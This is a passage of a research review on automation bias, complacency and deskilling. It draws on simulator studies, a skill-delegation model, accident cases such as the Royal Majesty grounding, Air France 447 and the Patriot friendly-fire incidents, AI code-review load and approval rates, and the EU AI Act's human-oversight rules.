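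In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers expected operators to lose track of the process. They had experts examine 17 probable cases, but concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur. A third study found that automating procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on how people handled failures. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that most participants in that study were engineers rather than licensed operators, and did not have to use the automated procedures.

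The fourth study provides their main evidence. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report that licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. The crews' situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the meta-analysis predicts. The expected effects on workload and on handling a failure did not appear.

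Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer system that guided the crews through the procedures kept working. A system that helps people manage faults might well help them more when it is more automated, as long as it does not fail itself. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. It measured awareness by asking operators which readings had been important. Wickens and colleagues objected that someone can know a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

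They also point out that the study had only eight crews, and that the operators reported more difficulty at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning responded to the concern about the small sample by adding data from two more scenarios. This gave the test much more statistical power, but they still found no effect on performance. They give less weight to the operators' reports of difficulty, because unfamiliarity with a new system could explain them.

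Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, defend a wider definition of automation failure, using three aviation safety events as examples. An automated system may work as designed and still leave its operators in trouble because a sensor gives it wrong data or a part it depends on breaks. This seems right, and the stuck valve is close to the kind of emergency Bainbridge had in mind. But it doesn't test how operators respond when a system recommends the wrong step, since a crew could be good at handling stuck valves and still follow a bad recommendation.

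There is some evidence of the disputed drawback among professionals. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment found extra harm from wrong recommendations, but Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 list of studies in complex settings records only its result for routine performance. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* reports contrary evidence from an experiment in a complex control environment. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, during both disruption and normal running, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level. An intermediate level gave much of the benefit, possibly at lower cost.

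Jamieson and Skraaning go further in their response to the researcher David Kaber. They doubt that experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think such systems differ in kind from simple ones. If they are right, nobody should use the average from 18 experiments to decide how far to automate a control room. But their own null results would be no better as a guide to a different control room. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open, which seems fair. A designer would learn more by testing the particular system with its intended operators, including some tests in which the aid is wrong.

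Neither side has tested Bainbridge's premise that skill fades without use. The students had learned their tasks shortly before the experiments, and the licensed crews brought skills from their ordinary jobs. Changing the degree of automation for one session shows how people cope that day, but not how they would cope after five years of the machine doing most of the work.

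## How bias, complacency and deskilling feed one another over time

Automation bias, complacency and deskilling may strengthen one another over months or years. Suppose a radiologist uses a program that marks possible abnormalities on scans and is nearly always right. She checks its marks less, so she gets less practice at reading scans and becomes worse at noticing a wrong mark. Reading scans without the program then feels harder, so she relies on it even more. Researchers have tested parts of this cycle, but no experiment appears to have followed the same people through all of it.

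| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Correct outputs lead to less checking | Experimental, mostly over a few hours |
| Less checking leads to less practice | Argued, with little direct evidence |
| Less practice leads to weaker ability to check | Experimental for learners, mixed and mostly observational for experts |
| Weaker ability leads to more reliance | Correlational |

### The links in the chain

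Experiments support the link from correct outputs to less checking, but the effect within one session can be small. In Manzey's study, students who had never seen the aid fail still opened 92% of the readings they needed. There is also some evidence for the link over longer periods. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed misinformation with an AI over four weeks, and the rate at which they passively agreed with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%.

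People lose practice by checking less only if the checking exercised their skill. A radiologist who reads the whole scan to test a mark is practising her skill, but one who glances at the mark is not. Manzey's first experiment ended with the students working without an aid. Students whose aid had carried out the repairs were no better at controlling the system by hand than at the start, while the other students had improved. Yet all the groups with an aid got better at diagnosing faults, about as much as students who had never had one, perhaps because they had kept checking the aid's diagnoses. This is a guess, because the experimenters assigned the aids but not the amount of checking.

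The best evidence that lack of practice weakens checking comes from learners, such as the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study, who did worse on debugging questions after using a chatbot. The colonoscopy studies of experienced doctors had conflicting results, and they measured how well doctors found polyps without AI, not how well they caught the AI's errors. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who relied on AI more were worse at detecting its errors but no less confident. Reliance may weaken people's ability to check, or people who are bad at checking may rely on AI more.

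*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) describes the "confidence vs. trust hypothesis", that people use a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves. This could explain why weaker ability would lead to more reliance. It fits the finding that less experienced pathologists relied more on AI in Rosbach's experiment, although they also differed from the more experienced ones in other ways.

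But the hypothesis concerns confidence, and people can lose a skill without losing confidence in it. In the four-week misinformation study, 27% of participants belonged to a group that reported getting better at detecting false news while its measured performance fell. People like this would have no new reason to rely on the machine, so losing skill might not make them rely on it more. They might still be dangerous supervisors, because they would overestimate how well they check the machine's work. Reliance can also grow without any loss of skill. The chess students with a help button came to ask for help twice as often while their chess was improving.

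### Learned carelessness and correction

Parasuraman and Manzey's model of complacency and automation bias has two feedback loops. The first strengthens while nothing goes wrong. A person skips a check, the output turns out to be right, and she has saved some time. She then trusts the machine a little more and skips the next check more readily. This habit is called learned carelessness. The second loop corrects the first, because when she notices a failure, she trusts the machine less and watches it more closely.

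A single failure can reduce trust sharply. In John Lee and Neville Moray's 1992 study of a simulated pasteurisation plant, trust fell after a fault and recovered only gradually. In Manzey's second experiment, students who met a wrong diagnosis at the start needed about 20 correct ones to regain their original level of trust, and they never came to trust the aid as much as students who had not yet seen it fail. They kept opening nearly all the readings needed to check the aid, even as their trust returned.

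That session lasted only two hours. If a machine fails once in 1,000 cases, its user will see far more than 20 correct outputs between failures, so her trust will probably have recovered long before the next failure. It is unknown whether she would also keep checking after her distrust had faded if she used the machine for several months.

Some researchers have found a first-failure effect, in which people handle the first automation failure worse than later ones. The students in Manzey's experiment showed this effect, though a longer run of correct diagnoses beforehand did not make the first failure harder to catch. Other experiments suggest that people learn little from early failures. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people using automation with constant reliability met many failures and still missed two-thirds of them. In Beck's study of emissions figures, it made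 no difference whether the AI's first three suggestions were right or wrong.

These results may differ partly because people learn only from failures they notice. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, for example, people became less likely to follow a consistently wrong model only when they learned the correct answers.

An unnoticed failure reinforces learned carelessness because it looks like a success. Suppose a machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and its user catches 8 of them. If she becomes less careful and catches only 2, the machine will seem four times as reliable as before, although it has not changed. She will take the 8 errors she misses for correct results, which gives her more reason to skip the next check.

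Deskilling makes this worse. Noticing a failure can make a careless user more careful, but a user who has lost the skill to recognise failures will notice fewer of them, however carefully she looks. She then gets fewer warnings when she most needs them. Sometimes the harm from an error reveals it later, as when a patient comes back with a cancer that the radiologist missed, but by then the radiologist may have accepted thousands more outputs.

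### Seven years at an accounting firm

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the most complete account of the chain in a real workplace. It draws on 25 interviews, mostly with staff of an accounting firm that had used specialised software for seven years to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The software calculated how much value the assets lost each year, for both the accounts and the tax return, and produced a finished tax report.

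The accountants remained legally responsible for these reports but gradually stopped examining them. They seldom used the function that explained the software's calculations, and one recalled losing interest during training because the software already contained the rules. Another copied the software's suggested replies when the tax office asked questions. The firm made one employee responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date but did not test whether the others were learning. Managers saw the work getting done faster and had no obvious reason to spend money on maintaining the accountants' skills.

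In 2015 the firm replaced the software with a general system that had no such functions. Some months later, clients and the tax office began to find mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between depreciation for accounting and for tax, because the accountants had not known the old software did this for them. The firm had to call in the software company's consultants to correct the figures. The accountants then retrained, wrote manuals and worked through cases by hand, and by mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

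However, the old software had not failed. For seven years the accountants lost nothing by trusting it, so nothing triggered the correcting loop. The harm came when managers removed the software without knowing how much their staff depended on it. The case is therefore good evidence that people can stop checking and lose a skill without noticing, but it does not show how many software errors the accountants would have missed.

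Rinta-Kahila and colleagues built their causal model from what people remembered in interviews that began only after the software was gone. No one tested the accountants' skills before, during or after its use. Some of the accountants had joined the department at about the time the software arrived, so part of the apparent deskilling may have been a failure to learn the skill in the first place.

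### A model of skill and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how reliance and skill change together. A person faces a long series of similar tasks. Her skill is $\theta$, which runs from 0 to 1, and she delegates a share $p$ of the tasks to an AI whose skill is $\theta_a$. The loss from a task, meaning how far the result falls short of perfect, is $L = (1-\theta)^2$ if she does it and $L_a = (1-\theta_a)^2$ if the AI does. Her skill changes at the rate

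$$\dot{\theta} = \theta(1-\theta)\left[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta p\,\theta\right],$$

and the share she delegates changes at the rate

$$\dot{p} = \kappa\,(L - L_a)\,p(1-p).$$

In the skill equation, $(1-p)(1-\theta)$ is what she learns from doing tasks herself. It shrinks as she approaches perfect skill, because there is less left to learn. The term $\Delta p\,\theta$ is what she forgets by delegating, and $\Delta$ sets how fast her skill decays. In the delegation equation, she delegates more when the AI's results are better than her own and less when they are worse, and $\kappa$ sets how fast she adjusts. The factors $\theta(1-\theta)$ and $p(1-p)$ keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

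If she always delegated the same share, her skill would settle at one level wherever it began. With a decay rate of 2, someone who always delegates a third of her tasks ends up with a skill of 0.5. But when delegation responds to results, there are two stable outcomes. She either reaches full skill and delegates nothing, or loses all her skill and delegates everything. A curve divides the starting points that lead to one outcome from those that lead to the other. It passes through a saddle point, where learning balances forgetting and her results equal the AI's, at

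$$\theta = \theta_a, \qquad p = \frac{1-\theta_a}{1-\theta_a+\Delta\theta_a}.$$

With the paper's default values (an AI skill of 0.5 and a decay rate of 2), the saddle point is at a human skill of 0.5 and a delegated share of 1/3. If the AI's skill rises to 0.8, the saddle point moves to a human skill of 0.8 and a delegated share of 1/9. The table shows what happens to two people who both start with a skill of 0.5.

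| AI's skill | Starts by delegating 30% | Starts by delegating 37% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Ends with full skill, delegating nothing | Ends with no skill, delegating everything |
| 0.8 | Ends with no skill, delegating everything | Ends with no skill, delegating everything |

With the weaker AI, a small difference in how much the two people delegate at first leads to opposite outcomes. The person who delegates 30% still learns slightly faster than she forgets. Her work soon becomes better than the AI's, so she delegates less and learns faster. The person who delegates 37% forgets slightly faster than she learns, so she falls behind the AI and delegates more.

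With a better AI, more people end up at the low-skill outcome because they need more skill before their own work looks better than the AI's. When the AI's skill is 0.8, the person who starts by delegating 30% of her tasks still learns at first, but the AI's results are so much better than hers that she keeps delegating more, until she has too little practice to catch up. Skill is also easier to lose at high levels, where she has less left to learn and more to forget. When her own skill is 0.8, delegating just over a ninth of her tasks is enough to make it decline.

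Good results can hide this decline for a long time. Huang and Vishnoi prove that people who start out less skilled than the AI will eventually do worse than if they had never had it, even if their results are better at first. Overestimating the AI affects delegation as a better AI would, so it also widens the range of starting points that end in low skill. People who learn from reading the AI's work keep some skill in the low-skill outcome. If this learning is as strong as the forgetting, they end up with half the AI's skill.

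### What the model leaves out

Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to data, and they present it as a description of possible patterns, not a forecast. The outcomes are extreme partly because of the equations they chose. In the main version, skill falls to zero because they set zero as the level to which unused skill decays, whereas a real accountant who stopped practising would presumably retain some skill.

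*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a similar model and draws a bleaker conclusion. In its equations, the rate of learning is proportional to the skill a person still has, so once skill is close to zero, removing the AI cannot restore it. But every expert started with no skill and learned from teachers, books and practice. The accountants relearned their work within about two years, although they still had some of their skill and had outside help.

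Huang and Vishnoi's model leaves out checking, which is a more serious omission for safety. In the model, a person either does a task herself or hands it to the AI and accepts whatever it produces. The model therefore has no catch rate and cannot represent automation bias or complacency. If checking the AI's work gives people useful practice, someone who delegates every task but checks the results thoroughly might keep much of her skill. The model also assumes that an evaluator scores the results, so that people can compare their work with the AI's. People who don't notice the AI's failures would make this comparison badly, and the version of the model in which people misjudge the AI's skill captures only part of that problem.

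The prediction of long-term loss also assumes that a person who keeps practising will end up better than the AI, since her skill can reach 1 while the AI's stays below that. But on many tasks AI already outperforms the best people. If human skill could not rise above 0.7 and the AI's were 0.9, the loss per task would be 0.09 for the most practised person and 0.01 for the AI, so delegating everything would give better results permanently.

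Human skill could still help people catch the AI's errors and work when the AI is unavailable. Suppose the AI makes errors in 1% of cases, the best person working alone makes errors in 5%, and the AI is unavailable 1% of the time. A skilled supervisor catches 30% of the AI's errors and never overturns a correct answer. A deskilled supervisor catches none of the AI's errors and, when working alone, makes errors in 40% of cases.

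| Arrangement | Cases that end in error |
|---|---|
| AI with a skilled supervisor | 0.74% |
| AI with a deskilled supervisor | 1.39% |
| Skilled person who never uses AI | 5% |

Deskilling nearly doubles the errors in this example, but giving up the AI to avoid deskilling would be much worse. If even a skilled person could catch none of the AI's errors, her skill would matter only during outages. If there were also no outages, losing the skill would not make the results worse, though people might have other reasons to want to keep it.

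### Studies that follow people over time

Few studies have measured reliance and skill in the same people over long periods. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports that most experiments last a single session, and that the longer ones measure whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason without it. One of its examples is a field study by Kahr and colleagues, in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI more over time although they knew it was imperfect. Their growing trust could reflect either learned carelessness or a sound judgment that the tool was useful.

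Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months. Daily AI use rose from 11 of 21 people in the first survey to 22 of 23 in the third. People also reported declining confidence that they could verify their answers to difficult problems. They seem to have relied more on AI while becoming less able to check their answers.

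However, the surveys can't establish either trend. People joined and left between them, with 21, 36 and 23 participants in turn, so some of the rise in daily use may reflect who took part. Hümmer and colleagues had no comparison group and did no statistical tests. They report accuracy of 95.2% on the easiest problem and 47.8% on the hardest, but this is a difference between problems, not a decline over time. They call their results exploratory and say that six months is too short to determine what happens to skills.

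The four-week misinformation study came closer to measuring both reliance and skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that the AI improved people's accuracy while they were using it, but their accuracy before getting its help did not detectably improve from one session to the next. Their accuracy on new items immediately after using the AI declined over the weeks. The study had no group that worked without AI throughout, so we can't tell whether the AI caused this decline or whether people grew bored or the later items were harder.

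A four-month study by Kosmyna and colleagues compared people who wrote essays with AI to people who used a search engine or no tool. According to *Brainrot* (2026), the AI group showed weaker brain connectivity and had difficulty recalling parts of their essays. *Brainrot* treats these findings as signs of cognitive decline, but poor recall of an essay does not show that. People naturally remember less of a passage they did not write, whether or not their own ability to write has declined.

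Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measuring skill separately by testing people periodically with the AI switched off, then dividing the change in their performance by the time between tests. If a person's unaided accuracy fell from 80% to 74% over a year, the rate would be −0.5 percentage points a month. Di Santi and Florida have tried this measure only in a simulation. Huang and Vishnoi add that researchers should choose the unaided tasks at random, because the tasks people choose to do themselves may be unusually easy or familiar.

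A study of the whole chain could recruit several hundred professionals who do not yet use AI for a particular task, give it to a randomly chosen half, and follow everyone for at least a year. Every few months, both halves would do some cases alone, to measure their unaided skill, and review the same set of AI outputs, some of them wrong, to measure how many errors they catch. In the half with AI, the researchers would also record what people looked at before accepting an output and how much work they delegated when they had a choice.

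Comparing the two halves would show how AI use affects people, but not whether each change causes the next. To test that, the researchers would have to alter individual steps in the process. They could randomly assign some AI users to do a fifth of their cases alone, and others to be told about every error they had missed. If lack of practice makes people worse at checking, those who do some cases alone should catch more errors than other AI users. If weaker ability then leads to more reliance, they should also delegate less when free to choose. If failing to notice errors makes people less careful, those told about their missed errors should check more.

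To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, such a study would need each group to review about 290 wrong outputs in total, and more in practice because one person's results tend to be similar. If unaided skill fell while the catch rate held steady, the third link in the chain would be missing, and deskilling would matter mainly during outages.

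## Human oversight as a safeguard in systems that include AI

Organisations often justify using an imperfect AI system by saying that a person will check its work. A hospital might argue that its program misses 1% of cancers and its radiologists miss 3%, so only 3 cancers in 10,000 will get past both. Multiplying the two rates is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that a radiologist is no more likely than usual to miss a cancer that the program missed.

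### Why the error rates do not multiply

The correct calculation uses the chance that the person misses something when the machine has already missed it:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{machine misses}) \times P(\text{person misses} \mid \text{machine misses}).$$

The hospital used the radiologists' ordinary miss rate in place of the last term, and the two can be very different. In Skitka's flight simulation, students without an aid missed 3% of a set of events, while students whose aid failed to announce the same events missed 41%. If an aid misses 1% of events, the first rate gives 3 uncaught failures per 10,000 events and the second gives 41, so assuming independence would understate the uncaught failures by a factor of about 14.

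Errors can also coincide because the same cases are hard for both person and machine. A tumour too faint for the program to detect may also be too faint for the radiologist, even if she never sees the program's output. In the breast-screening study by Alberdi and colleagues, readers working without the program's output missed more than half of the cancers it failed to mark. The absence of a mark therefore multiplied their misses by only about 1.5, compared with nearly 14 in the simulator.

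The effect was in the same direction in both experiments but differed in size, so a hospital cannot use the miss rate from either. A real system may fail far less often than Skitka's aid did, which probably makes people watch it less, but professionals also have more training and more to lose than students do. An organisation has to measure the last term in the equation with its own staff while the aid is running.

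### The Royal Majesty

Checks also fail together when they depend on the same source of information. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the official US investigation, traces the accident to a loose cable.

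About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and compass heading and ignores wind and current. It chirped for one second and displayed the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen in the chart room, behind the main console. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark. Wind and sea then pushed the ship off course by roughly half a mile an hour, and nobody noticed for more than a day.

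On paper, the crew had plenty of ways to discover the error.

| Check | Why it did not reveal the error |
|---|---|
| An alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate | Both now came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed |
| Officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour | They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver |
| The captain looked at the chart and the electronic map | Both showed positions from the GPS receiver |
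| An alarm sounded in shallow water | It was set to 0 metres instead of the usual 3 |
| A separate radio system, Loran-C, also gave the position | The officers did not systematically compare it with the GPS |

The first three checks could only repeat the receiver's error, however carefully the crew did them. The hourly plotting may have done harm, since it gave the captain a chart full of handwritten positions that looked like independent confirmation. Only the depth alarm and Loran-C could have exposed the error, and the investigators thought the depth alarm might have given 40 minutes' warning.

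The officers also had visual evidence that the ship was off course. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected one but did not check by sight which buoy it was. It probably marked a wreck well to the west of the planned route. Later the lookouts reported red lights that should not have been there, and then blue and white water ahead. The second officer took no action. Because the GPS showed the ship on track, he had also told the captain that he had seen the next buoy when he had not. This is a clear case of automation bias, since he had contrary evidence and time to consider it.

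The NTSB listed over-reliance first in its statement of the probable cause, but it also listed the cruise line's failure to train its officers properly, faults in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. The investigators also criticised international standards for training officers and for designing such systems. The ship's builders could have connected the receiver to a loud external alarm, which would have alerted the crew shortly after they left Bermuda. Either a better alarm or more vigilant officers would probably have prevented the accident.

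### Air France 447

The crew of Air France Flight 447 had trouble taking over from the automation, not checking it. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the captain left the cockpit at about 2:02 a.m. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the two copilots suddenly had to fly by hand.

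Their control inputs destabilised the aircraft, and it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to give enough lift. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three pilots recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the trouble began. The crash killed 216 passengers and 12 crew (AeroSafety World, 2012).

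The pilots knew the autopilot had stopped, and they had not followed bad advice from it. They were the backup for a failure of this kind, but the ice that caused the autopilot to disconnect also deprived them of reliable speed readings. Pilots' usual record of flying by hand would therefore have been a poor guide to how well they could replace the autopilot that night. To estimate that, an airline would have to test them without warning and with the same instruments missing.

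The BEA found that the copilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They may therefore never have acquired the skill they needed, although many people have cited the crash as an example of deskilling. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), for example, reports a concern that Airbus's approach of protecting pilots from their own errors had made them too dependent on automation.

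The accident had other causes. The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure, and the copilot who was not flying was slow to notice that the aircraft had left its flight path. Kahn and colleagues also blame the large number of alerts, which made the situation hard to understand. The BEA's 41 recommendations cover areas including training, simulators, cockpit design, aircraft certification and the arrangements for relieving a captain.

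### Patriot and AEGIS

The operators' rules and training played a larger part in the accidents involving the US Army's Patriot system. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and shoots down threats. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

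The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as a radar-homing missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes Patriot crews as trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

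The inquiry found many other contributory factors. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not only those Iraq was known to have. The rules of engagement did not adequately protect friendly aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. They also lacked one set of codes for the system that identifies friendly aircraft by radio, and the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The air route planners had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account.

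The loss of the Tornado is therefore a less clear case of automation bias than the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*. The Patriot crew checked for a friendly radio signal and found none. With a minute to decide and no view of the wider airspace, they had little evidence available to them that the computer was wrong.

The Army psychologist John Hawley recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that after this accident, commanders tried to add a human check by keeping the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers "to ready", meaning only to prepare them. He did not know, or did not remember, that this would remove the last human decision, because the batteries under his command were in automatic mode. One of them fired, and the interceptor found no missile at its destination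 and homed in on the F/A-18.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the conditions in Iraq. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, almost certainly successfully. It also mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know the rate of such mistakes per engagement, which was 2 in 11, or 18%, by Hawley's count. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period, so the rate per sortie was about 0.005%, which makes the system look extremely reliable.

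Lack of practice may also have contributed. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". The Defense Science Board noted that there was often too little data to establish causes exactly. It recommended giving operators more control, fixing the radio identification system and improving communication between units.

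The US Navy's AEGIS system can also fire by itself, but Kahn and colleagues describe a larger role for people. Several qualified sailors help to identify each radar track, even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual warns them that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty.

This did not prevent a much deadlier error in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. Trusting the system more would probably have helped them. They were already fighting Iranian vessels, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

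The comparison shows that keeping a human decision in the process does not fully determine how the process works. It cannot show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer, because the services had different missions and such accidents are too rare to compare. In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the rules require. Yet Hawley does not want operators to approve every shot, because people who intervened too much could be overwhelmed by a large number of incoming missiles.

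### When AI produces more than people can read

Unlike a Patriot crew that had a minute to make one decision, people who review AI's work may have enough time for any one item but not for all of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that output per engineer should double with the help of AI. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they take effect.

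By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages understate the change in how many pull requests people left unread, because the total number was growing. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The table applies the study's approximate shares to these two totals.

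| What people did with the pull request | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but on a smaller share of the total. The number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold, and the number that people approved without comment nearly tripled.

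These approvals could mean that reviewers had stopped reading carefully, or that the AI reviewers had caught the obvious problems first and left people with nothing to add. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments after the mandate and took about 20% longer to get through review. Reviewers who were deferring to AI would have commented less and finished sooner.

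The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the remaining human review was adequate, because someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it. He and colleagues also warn that these measures miss incidents, many defects, and code that will be hard to maintain.

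An AI reviewer can reduce the work of human reviewers, but its independence as a check depends on which errors it misses. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. This suggests that one AI adds a different perspective to a group of human reviewers, and that a second AI adds less. But two reviewers who raise the same valid criticisms may still miss different errors, so the figures do not directly measure the risk that an AI reviewer will miss a fault introduced by an AI.

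Scientific journals have a similar problem with volume. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Reviewers once treated clear, thorough prose as a rough sign of careful work, which helped them decide how closely to read. AI can now write such prose on demand, so reviewers have lost this guide just as they have more to read.

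### What approval rates show

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, often ask the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. The high rate could mean that users were approving requests without checking them, or that they were checking them and finding nearly all of them acceptable.

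Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful, and two users each approve 930. The first reads every request and refuses all 50 harmful ones and 20 harmless ones. The second refuses 70 at random and stops only 3 or 4 of the harmful ones. Their approval rates are identical, but the first user's catch rate is 100% and the second's is about 7%.

A user who approves every request catches no harmful ones, though this matters only if some requests were harmful. For any other user, the approval rate doesn't show how many harmful requests were caught, so to detect bias a researcher has to know which requests the user should have refused. The time spent on each request would also help, since nobody can read a long command in half a second. But a quick approval may be sensible if the command only lists the files in a folder.

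In another 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This could be a better use of their attention, but it makes them supervisors of a usually reliable machine, with the difficulties of that role. The interruption rates do not measure how many of the agent's errors users caught.

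### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems, such as those for screening job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much.

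Awareness alone is weak protection, since many of Manzey's students followed a wrong diagnosis despite an explicit warning. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a regulator could reasonably ask a company for evidence that it is. The article does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or explicitly require a company to test how many they find.

The Article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because two people who see the same AI suggestion, or who each expect the other to be careful, may make the same mistake. In Skitka's study, pairs of students did no better than students working alone.

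Companies do not yet have to meet these requirements. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require. The policies then make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person in charge instead of showing that the system is good enough to use.

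Whether an imperfect human check does harm depends on what the agency would have done without it. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse a benefit in 1% of cases, and a program would do so in 2%. The agency assumes that reviewers will catch 80% of the program's errors, which would reduce wrongful refusals to 0.4%, so it adopts the program. If the reviewers actually catch 30%, the rate rises from 1% to 1.4%. But if the agency would have used the program anyway, the same reviewers have reduced wrongful refusals from 2% to 1.4%.

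Green's argument is therefore strongest where the promise of oversight decides whether an agency adopts a system. The review covered governments, and a company eager to cut costs may not need that reassurance. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and to give evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case.

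In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's examples is Air France 447.

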